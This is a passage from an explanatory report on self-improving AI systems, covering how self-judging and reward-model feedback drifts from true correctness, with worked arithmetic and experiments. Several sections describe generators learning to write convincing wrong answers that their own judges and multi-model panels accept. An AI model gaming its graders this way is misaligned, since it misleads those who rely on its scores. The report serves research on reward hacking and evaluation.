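# Self-Improving AI and External Feedback: How Internal Judges Drift from Real-World Results

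## The self-improvement loop and where its feedback comes from

A self-improving AI system attempts a task, obtains scores for its attempts, and changes itself so that later attempts score higher. Most such systems today run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, write code and operate other software. The idea dates back to at least 1966, when the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that could design more capable successors. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO wrote, altered and tested its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on the user, who read the output and removed unproductive rules by hand, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*.

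Anyone who builds a self-improving system must decide who or what scores its work. The model can grade itself, which costs almost nothing. Scores from tests, people and events outside the model usually take longer to get and cost more, but they don't repeat the model's own mistakes.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a language model to get better at maths and has 1,000 problems but no answer key. One round of self-improvement then goes like this.

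1. Generate. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, 8,000 in all. Chance plays a part in how a language model writes, so the eight differ.
2. Score. The same model receives each solution back, with an instruction to check the reasoning and reply "correct" or "incorrect".
3. Update. A training program takes the solutions marked "correct" and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it becomes more likely to write solutions like these.

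The next round starts from the changed model. Since the same model writes and grades here, the grader has changed too, and nobody has checked whether its grading improved.

Ren and colleagues put this in a general form. They write an AI agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold: the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. One round is then

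Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁, …, Aₜ; Eₜ)

Eₜ is the learning signal from running the agent (the first two steps above), and U is the rule that turns this signal into a lasting change. The formula includes the earlier versions A₁ to Aₜ because a developer may want to return to one of them if an update makes things worse. Under this definition, notes that the model keeps while working on a single problem and then discards do not count as self-improvement.

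The maths model could therefore improve without changing its weights. It could add a line to its prompt ("test small cases first"), store a useful lemma in memory, write a small factoring program, or change the control logic so that hard problems get more attempts. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster, easier to reverse and open to inspection, while weight changes take more computing but carry over to more tasks. Both kinds of change have the same scoring problem. If the system keeps a new prompt because the grader accepted more solutions, any fault in the grader is now built into the prompt.

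### How a score becomes a change

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a number called a reward, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In the textbook version, the reward comes from the environment, but Ren and colleagues note that self-improving agents increasingly produce their own.

Preference training works from comparisons instead. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a better and a worse solution to the same problem and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to keep the weights from changing too much. DPO needs no separate scoring model during training, but someone or something still has to mark which solution is better.

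A reward model is a network that developers train on past judgments, often people's choices between two answers, until it can predict the judgment on a new answer. It then replaces the people, and a training run can query it millions of times.

### Judges, checks and two kinds of error

Papers in this area use "judge", "verifier", "critic" and "evaluator" loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reserves "verifier" for scorers that are guaranteed to be sound and "judge" for learned or prompted scorers that are not. This report instead classifies scorers by where their information comes from, which matters more for drift. The *generator* is the model or agent that writes the outputs and changes in response to scores. An *internal judge* is any scorer that works only from model outputs and model knowledge, whether it is the generator itself, another model, or a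 vote among the generator's answers. An *external check* is a result that the system does not produce by its own judgement, such as an executed test, a reference answer or a measured outcome. The *true score* is the score on whichever external check a study treats as ground truth.

A judge can make two kinds of error: rejecting correct outputs and accepting wrong ones. Its *true-positive rate* is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. In an invented example, 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. It accepts 54 of the correct solutions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 66. The *judge-truth gap* is the share accepted minus the share correct, which here is 66% − 60%, or 6 percentage points.

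Now suppose that after some rounds of training the generator still gets 60 out of 100 solutions right, but its wrong solutions have become more convincing and the false-positive rate has risen to 60%. The judge now accepts 54 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, for a total of 78. Its acceptance rate has risen by 12 points, although the number of correct solutions hasn't changed. The gap between the acceptance rate and the true success rate has grown from 6 points to 18, and *drift* refers to this growth over rounds.

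The gap is a net figure, so opposite errors can cancel out. A judge that rejects 6 correct solutions and accepts 6 wrong ones has a gap of zero. To measure the gap or the two rates, a developer needs problems with known answers. A *hidden check set* is a collection of such problems that neither the generator nor the judge ever sees.

The example is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once they use it as a target. This happens because training towards the judge's score favours both good solutions and solutions the judge overrates. Once the easy gains in quality run out, finding solutions the judge overrates may be the easier way to raise the score. *Overoptimisation* is training so far towards the judge's score that the true score levels off or falls. Chen and colleagues recount experiments with reward models that found this effect.

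### Eight sources of feedback

The table runs roughly from cheap and quick to dear and slow, with the maths model as the example.

| Source | What it can observe | Cost | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-score | The solution's text, plus what the generator already knows | One model call | Seconds |
| Vote among answers | Whether several attempts reach the same final answer | Several attempts per problem; counting is almost free | Seconds to minutes |
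| Separate judge model | The solution's text, plus what another model knows | One model call | Seconds |
| Learned reward model | The solution's text, compared with patterns in past verdicts | Little per score, after the cost of collecting verdicts | Seconds, though the verdicts may be old |
| Executed test or proof checker | Whether code gives the expected output, or whether every step of a formal proof is valid | Little computing; much labour to write tests or formalise problems | Seconds to hours |
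| Simulator | What happens inside a model of the world | Computing, plus the work of building it | Minutes to days |
| Human rater | Whatever the rater reads, knows and looks up | Dollars per verdict | Minutes to weeks |
| Deployed outcome | What happened when somebody relied on the solution | A real trial, and the damage if it fails | Days to years |

Ranking the feedback sources by reliability gives a different order. Chen and colleagues put proof checkers at the top, then executed tests, then learned judges, and the model's own confidence or self-agreement at the bottom. A proof checker takes few resources to run and is the hardest of the eight sources to fool, but most tasks have nothing like it. Across the 1,250 papers they collected, demonstrated self-improvement tended to be stronger where the feedback ranked higher. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and some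 of it may reflect the tasks, since maths and code have the best checkers and may also be easier to improve on.

Feedback can be more or less external. If the generator writes the unit tests for its own code, the computer does run them, but the generator chose what to test. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it received. If a model made a small error when translating the problem into that statement, the checker will certify a correct proof of the wrong statement. A reward model is built from people's verdicts, but it counts as an internal judge because people add no new verdicts when the generator starts writing something new. A simulator's feedback is external only to the extent that the simulator matches the world. Human raters who see only the model's own account of its work can judge the work only through that account.

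A useful test of feedback is whether the generator could change the verdict by writing differently while the facts stay the same. It can change a self-score this way but mostly not a measured outcome, unless the measurement is itself a stand-in, such as a student's star rating of a solution used in place of the student's next exam result.

### What a verdict costs

A judge model might read a problem, a solution and instructions totaling 2,000 tokens (text fragments, mostly shorter than a word) and write a 200-token verdict. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's stronger models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input costs 0.8 cents and the verdict 0.4 cents, for a total of 1.2 cents. The same call costs 3 cents with GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's list prices, and would cost 0.03 cents with either company's smallest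 current model.

If a mathematician needs fifteen minutes per solution, the pay for each solution is $13.25 to $18.50 at the rate of $53 to $74 an hour in Mercor's *Mathematicians*, a job listing for people who write maths tasks and examine models' reasoning for an AI laboratory. It is $12.54 at the 2024 median of $50.17 an hour on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians* page. Both figures cover only pay, and an employer's full cost would be higher.

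At the Mercor rates, an expert's verdict costs about 1,100 to 1,500 times as much as an Opus call. Judging the 8,000 solutions in one round costs $96 with Opus. Experts would need 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person, and would cost $106,000 to $148,000.

The ratio assumes that the judge gives a short verdict. If the judge writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, its call costs 11.2 cents and the expert is only about 120 to 165 times as expensive. An external check can also cost less than the judge if somebody has already written a good test. Once a customer has used up a monthly free allowance, Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for running code, with a five-minute minimum. A short test therefore costs 0.4 cents, a third of the price of a judge call with a short verdict. External checks are expensive when a person has to do the checking or the developer has to wait for an outcome.

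### Why a closed loop cannot correct its own feedback

Outside feedback is expensive, which makes doing without it appealing. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, works out what that would involve. It argues from definitions and reports no experiments.

Schaul imagines a closed system, with nothing going in or out. An agent learns inside it, and an observer outside it makes the assessment that defines good performance. Because that assessment can never reach the agent, the agent must learn from something already inside the system, such as a reward function, a critic, or a store of recorded preferences. These are all proxies for the observer's purpose, and they have to match that purpose at the start and keep matching it as the agent changes.

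Schaul argues that reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct a system's behaviour but does not correct the feedback itself. If the maths judge accepts proofs that skip the hard step by writing "clearly", more training will not expose the fault, because the judge's standard is the only one in the loop. The generator will instead get better at leaving out hard steps. A developer could add a second judge to assess the first, but the second judge also needs a standard, and in a closed system that standard is another proxy.

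Schaul sets two conditions for self-improvement to work in principle, assuming computing power keeps growing. The first is that feedback must stay aligned with the observer and carry enough information to learn from, without too much noise or delay. The second is coverage, which means the agent must keep producing attempts across everything the observer cares about, because it decides what data it learns from. Good feedback does not guarantee coverage, since even a flawless grader can't help a model improve at geometric proofs if the model only writes algebraic ones.

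He finds that no existing training method gives enough feedback for a closed system that learns through language. Predicting the next word of human text is grounded in real data, but it poorly matches what people later want from the model and cannot extrapolate beyond the data. Live human preferences are aligned by definition, but they come from outside, so the system is no longer closed. Training a reward model on recorded preferences closes it again, but the agent can exploit the reward model, which also does badly on unfamiliar outputs.

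In his more hopeful worked example, an agent writes mathematical statements and proofs inside a closed system that contains Lean (a program that checks formal proofs), a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas. The agent earns +1 for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection. It learns to break theorems into reusable lemmas, proves more and more theorems, and may eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about the distribution of prime numbers. That proof is the only result the observer is waiting for.

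This story is possible in principle, but Schaul concedes in a note that the example "sidesteps most of the challenge of feedback". Checking a proof in Lean gives the same judgment the observer would reach. The proxy can then differ from the real purpose only over which theorems are worth proving. For example, an agent could collect rewards for easy ones indefinitely. The difficulty returns without Lean, as in the running example, where the model grades its own prose solutions.

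Schaul is nonetheless optimistic. He proposes that agents train on many narrow "language games", each with its own rules and a scoring function that people can get right. The remaining judgement is which games are worth playing, and it can wait until the agent has played a game for a while and the results are visible. This is easier than scoring every sentence, but someone outside the loop still has to judge correctly.

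The argument is that nothing inside a closed loop can guarantee that it won't drift, not that every closed loop must. How much this matters depends on how good the proxy is and how strongly training optimizes against it. Developers also don't need to close the loop completely. Schaul himself expects the builders of a very capable system to keep checking it during training and step in where necessary. Nobody knows how much checking would be enough. Chen and colleagues list the minimum outside signal needed to keep a system improving as an open problem.

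## Why a model can improve by its own judgement

Models in closed loops often get better at maths and logic, even though a closed loop cannot guarantee that its own feedback is correct. The usual explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve but only a minute to check. If a language model can tell its good answers from its bad ones better than chance, it can train on the ones it judges to be good, without an answer key.

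### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into something researchers can measure. For a generator f and a judge g, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the generator's average true score, such as the share of its answers that are right. The judge gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns that score into a weight. In the simplest case w is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, so f[w(û_g)] is the generator with its rejected answers removed. The gap is then accuracy after filtering minus accuracy before. If f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model could gain from one round of its own judgement.

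The generation-verification gap differs from the judge-truth gap. Developers want the generation-verification gap to be large and the judge-truth gap to be small. A judge that accepts every answer has a generation-verification gap of zero, because it filters nothing out, but it has a large judge-truth gap when many answers are wrong.

To improve, a model needs a positive gap, attempts at each problem that vary in quality, and training that faithfully reproduces the filtered answers. If training loses ε in accuracy, the new model improves on the old one by at least gap − ε.

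### Two rounds of filtering

Suppose a generator writes 100 answers to a problem, 40 of them correct, and a judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 32 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are correct. If training then makes the generator write correct answers at that rate, about 73 of its next 100 answers will be correct. The judge will accept about 58 of those and about 5 of the wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers will be correct.

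Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 4. The odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3 after one round and 32:3 after two. When the two rates are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. From 100 answers, a judge that accepts 80% of both correct and wrong ones keeps 32 correct and 48 wrong, so 40% are still correct. A judge that accepts 10% of both does no better. If the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, training on its verdicts makes the generator worse.

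The calculation assumes that the two rates stay fixed while the generator changes. Training against a judge can raise the false-positive rate, and if that rate had reached 80% by the second round, the round would have added nothing.

The improvement also depends on all 100 answers belonging to one problem. Suppose instead that the model always gets 40 problems right and always gets 60 wrong. The filter still produces a training set that is 73% correct, but that set contains no correct answers to the 60 problems the model fails. Song and colleagues reweight the answers to each prompt separately, so the gap they measure would be zero in this case.

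### Sharpening: getting out what the model already has

The model receives no outside information during these two rounds. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information that the model lacks. To explain how the model can still improve, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it has knowledge it cannot easily use when it writes, and that self-improvement makes this knowledge easier to use. They call this process sharpening.

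Let r_self(y | x) be any score for a response y to a prompt x that comes from the model alone. A sharpened model answers, at least approximately, with the response that scores highest:

π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r_self(y | x)

The simplest such score is the log probability that the original model gives the whole response. This is easy to compute for a finished response, but finding the most probable response is much harder, because the model writes one token at a time and the number of possible responses is enormous. The search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method can always do it efficiently.

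Suppose a model writes the right solution to a problem with probability 0.4 and each of twelve wrong solutions with probability 0.05. It is right 40% of the time, even though the right solution is by far its favourite. One version of sharpening uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and its ideal result has the form

π_new(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r_self(y | x) / β)

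where β sets the strength of the penalty. With log-probability as the score and β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales. The right solution rises from 40% to 84%, and it approaches 100% as β shrinks. The same procedure would have driven accuracy towards zero if the favourite had been wrong.

Whether sharpening helps therefore depends on how often the model's most probable response is right. Huang and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 responses and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, the standard method of taking the most likely next token at each step. Training some of the models on responses chosen this way improved them too. Majority voting relies on a similar tendency for the most common answer to be right.

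### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extended the analysis to repeated rounds. In their setting the reward in round t is log π_t(y | x), the current model's log-probability for its own response. Their main theorem concerns y*_T, the response that the final model considers most likely after T rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it bounds the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure of this response:

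P[π_T(y*_T | x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ (1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of training examples per round, and δ is the level of doubt at which the model counts as unsure. κ₀ measures how diffuse the starting model is. It is the average, across prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response, so a model that gives that response a probability of 1% on every prompt has κ₀ = 100. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so several rounds can make a diffuse starting model confident even when a single round may fail to.

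The proof assumes that the class of models under training contains the ideal solution. It also assumes that two quantities stay above zero in every round and on every prompt: c, the lowest probability the model gives its most likely response, and γ, the margin between that response and the runner-up. Fu and colleagues derive the guarantee for linear softmax models, a simple family, and acknowledge that extending it to full transformers, the architecture behind current language models, remains an open problem.

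The larger limitation is that y*_T, which Fu and colleagues call the "optimal response", is optimal only by the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4 as the capital of Australia. Self-rewarding would make it almost certain of Sydney, and the theorem would count this as success. Fu and colleagues also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. It does help a model that starts with its probability spread over many answers, but it offers no protection when the most probable answer is itself the bias.

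### Facts are a hard case

If self-judgement only draws out what a model already has, it should do little for factual recall, because a model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against. Song and colleagues found this on 3,610 trivia questions. Alibaba's open 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2 72B, answered 41% correctly, and filtering by its own judgement changed that by less than one percentage point. The smaller models in the family did no better.

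In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could recognise it. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, though this gap usually closed with more training.

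The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues gave the model a candidate answer to judge, whereas a self-improving model has to write the right answer itself before it can select it. The gap they found also exists only for facts that the training data covers well enough for the model to recognise but not well enough for it to recall.

They then replaced each fact with a new version and continued training. The models switched to stating the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A model in this state would be a poor judge of whether an answer is up to date. The correct new answer also had to come from outside the model, in the new training text.

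### How much models have gained in practice

A task that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a particular model to check. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, Song and colleagues found a clear gap only in the largest models. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. On school maths problems, the gap, measured relative to the room left for improvement, grew with the amount of computing used in pre-training, provided the judging method was stable. The gap fell close to zero after two or three rounds of training, whatever the model's size.

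The best-known version of this approach is self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024. The model scores its own responses and trains by DPO to prefer the higher-scoring ones, over repeated rounds. Before the first round, though, the researchers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and good evaluations, which are an outside signal.

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, repeated the method without those examples, starting from Qwen3-8B. They measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares a system's answers with a reference model's. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, fell from 52.4% to 51.3%. Their own method, which reached 59.9%, has the model compare its answers in pairs and also trains it as a judge by rewarding verdicts that fit the overall ranking. So open-ended self-rewarding can raise scores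 without seed examples, but the result depends heavily on how the model judges. These scores are also based on a model's opinion, so they are weaker evidence than a count of correct answers.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself, a method called RLSR (reinforcement learning from self reward). They used tasks that a program can check. In the Countdown task, Qwen 2.5 7B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. With three of the four judging prompts tested, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20% over its starting point, much as it did when a formal checker supplied the rewards.

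That is a strong result for self-judgement, although true answers helped to choose the judge. Simonds and colleagues used them when revising the judge's prompt to reduce false positives, but did not use them in training.

The same model also wrote its own practice problems in integral calculus, solved them and judged the solutions. It reached 43% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement. Even if they mean percentage points, that is fewer than two of the exam's 20 problems. Performance then levelled off, and they suggest this was probably because the judge never improved. In another run, a model judged by GPT-4o rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scored 42% on the exam, so a judge can apparently be useful without being the better solver.

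### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between self-judgement and true answers. It uses logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Every puzzle has exactly one solution.

The model wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. Solutions it judged correct often enough became the preferred examples in DPO training pairs, and those it judged incorrect often enough became the rejected examples. The researchers discarded the rest. In a variant with revision, the judge described the errors and the generator produced a new solution. The comparison runs used true answers instead of the judge. Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the tests included puzzles with up to eight.

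| Model | Start | One round, own judgement | With revision | One round, true answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

For the Gemma models, the one-round column shows the best result from four thresholds for counting a verdict as confident. At the other three, the 1B model ended below where it started. A developer without an answer key would not know which threshold to choose.

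More rounds raised the 4B model's score only a little, from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%. Training on easy puzzles and then harder ones gave the best closed-loop result, 44.8%, compared with 53.3% when true answers guided both stages. Qi and colleagues put the general shortfall at 8 to 13 points, but they compare even single-round runs with a two-stage run on true answers. With one round each, the difference for the 4B model is 6 points.

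The 12B model is the exception, because with revision its score came within a point of the score from training on true answers. A capable enough model may therefore need less outside help on a task like this. The comparison favours self-judgement somewhat, since the run on true answers had no revision step. Qi and colleagues did not test whether the result holds for larger models.

They also measured the 4B judge on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions. Before training, it accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect solutions. After one round, it accepted 31 and 9, so in this case the judge improved along with the generator. By the odds rule above, a judge with the improved rates should lift a model from 41% to about 70% in the next round, but the model reached only 43.3%. The sample is small and the test puzzles were harder than the training puzzles, but the gap is large enough to suggest that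 the odds rule gives a best case. DPO only shifts a model towards the preferred answers, and many puzzles may have no correct answer among the model's attempts to prefer.

The results fit the sharpening account well. Over three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts barely moved, from 78.0% to 78.8%. Most of the gain came from the model answering correctly more often on puzzles it could already solve.

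The gains were smaller on ordinary maths. After training on 20,000 samples from a broad reasoning collection, the 4B model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but did not improve on school arithmetic. Qi and colleagues suspect that the judge cannot reliably spot plausible but flawed reasoning in open-ended solutions, though they could not separate this effect from that of the change in subject matter.

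### Can a model correct itself unaided?

This seems to conflict with a 2023 finding that language models often failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Self-correction is harder than filtering, which only requires choosing among finished answers. To correct itself, a model must notice the error and then produce a better answer. It can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

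Qi and colleagues found that when the 4B model revised its answers to 100 training puzzles once, it corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right ones wrong, raising the number correct from 59 to 74. The 1B model made nearly as many harmful changes as helpful ones. A capable enough model can therefore correct its own answers unaided on a suitable task, and the 2023 finding does not rule this out.

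The counts also suggest why revision so often fails. The 4B model repaired 66% of its wrong answers and spoiled 20% of its right ones. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy when more than about 76% of the answers start out right, because there are too few errors to repair to make up for the answers it spoils. A model that starts at 90% would fall to about 79% after one revision, unless it also spoiled fewer of its right answers.

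## How training against a judge raises scores without raising quality

Training can raise a judge's false-positive rate because a judge that reads a finished solution without an answer key can only rate how correct the solution looks. Most correct solutions look correct, but so do some wrong ones, such as a neatly laid out solution in which each step seems to follow but one line contains an arithmetic error.

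Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, all of them wrong. The judge rejects the five with obvious gaps and accepts the three that read smoothly. Preference training then makes smooth wrong solutions more likely and those with obvious gaps less likely. The judge will accept more of the model's next eight solutions, even though the model has learned nothing about how to solve the problem. This requires no intention to deceive the judge and no knowledge of its weaknesses.

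### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before quality suffers. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality and called it the "gold" model. The gold model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and recorded the gold model's scores along the way.

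They optimised in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no change to the language model's weights. The second was reinforcement learning, which updates the weights. For both, they tracked how far the optimised model had moved from the starting model using d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly, from about 5.9 at n = 1,000 to 10 at n = 60,000.

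Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. α sets how fast the gain builds up and β how fast it wears away, and both differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, with a gain of α²/(4β), and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the small reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. If the curves hold that far, best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

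Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising this distance had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score available at a given distance.

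The fall in quality must come from errors other than simple noise in the reward model, such as a tendency to overrate the unusual answers that heavy optimisation favours. If the model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scorers would partly mean choosing answers that were overrated by chance. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise.

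Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of training data to this picture. Under a simplified model in which answer quality follows a bell curve, they proved that the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model. If the peak gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

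In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed this pattern closely. The √(log M) curve explained at least 97% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% with noisy labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve in plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, but did not train any generators against the reward models or use human verdicts.

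### Zhou's experiment

In many self-improvement loops, the generator judges its own output, with no separate reward model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested the effects of this setup on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, mainly using the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

Qwen3 models solve most such problems when they can reason at length. Zhou switched the reasoning off and required a short answer in a fixed format, which kept accuracy near 20%. This left many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject, while the problems stayed the same.

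In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems and graded every answer without seeing the correct one. DPO then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same problem. The hidden check set was the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. A program compared the model's final answers with the reference answers.

The judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a longer version with five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained about the same.

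The paper's headline figure is a final judge-truth gap of 73.5 points, but 51 of those points were there before training because the judge was already very lenient. Drift accounts for the other 23 points.

### Where the gap comes from

The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

acceptance rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. The formula gives 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the measured rate. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

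gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge's false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects, barely changed. After training, the judge still accepted about 96% of correct answers, but it now accepted 91% of wrong ones. By the odds rule, one round of ideal filtering with the original judge would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.48. After training, the multiplier is only 1.07, so the judge has become almost useless as a filter.

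The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, because no false-positive rate can exceed 100%. This bound is a matter of arithmetic when accuracy and the gap are measured at the same time, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The empirical finding is how close the gap came to this limit during training. At the starting accuracy, the limit was 79 points.

The ceiling also explains why accurate generators are less prone to a large gap. When the model could reason at length on a harder variant of the same problems, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 8.6 points out of a possible 16.4. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it started at 89%, and the gap was −4 points, meaning the judge was slightly too strict. Developers often want a model to learn from problems it mostly gets wrong, and these problems leave the most room for a gap.

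To test whether the judge had become worse or the answers more convincing, Zhou had the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. On 128 test problems, its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 44% to 93%. The judge was the same in each comparison, so the answers had become more convincing. The newly convincing wrong answers were shorter on average, with a clean layout and faulty arithmetic.

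The second test kept the data and the training method, DPO, but rewarded answers that matched the reference. The judge's gap then moved by less than one point, which rules out DPO as the cause. But accuracy rose by only 3 points, so the setup gave the model little chance to improve even with the reference answers. The flat accuracy under the model's own judge is therefore weaker evidence of lost learning than it first appears.

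### Why a second opinion did not help much

If the generator had only exploited a quirk of its own judge, other models should have rejected its wrong answers. Zhou gave the answers to a larger Qwen model and to models from other developers, none of which had been used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each model accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
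| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, the generator itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of the 4B Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

Over three runs, the panel's average after training was 65%, so the run in the table is the mildest of them.

The strictness of a unanimous panel depends on its members making different mistakes. In a hypothetical case, half of all wrong answers look convincing and half look careless. Each judge accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the careless ones, or 50% overall. If three such judges made unrelated errors, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because they all respond to the same surface qualities, they jointly accept about 36%. If training then makes every careless wrong answer look convincing, the panel accepts 73% of wrong answers.

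Zhou proves a general version of this. If all judges respond to one shared signal of plausibility, and an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer, then no voting rule can reject an answer that every judge is almost certain to accept.

The panel failed mostly because each judge had become lenient towards these wrong answers, and only partly because the judges shared errors. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have accepted a wrong answer 47% of the time, the product of their individual rates after training. The measured rate was 55%, which made the panel barely stricter than Llama alone.

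Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73% over three runs. A 14-billion-parameter judge that played no part in the reward also went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%, so the generator had learned to write errors that convince judges in general.

### Making the judge answer first

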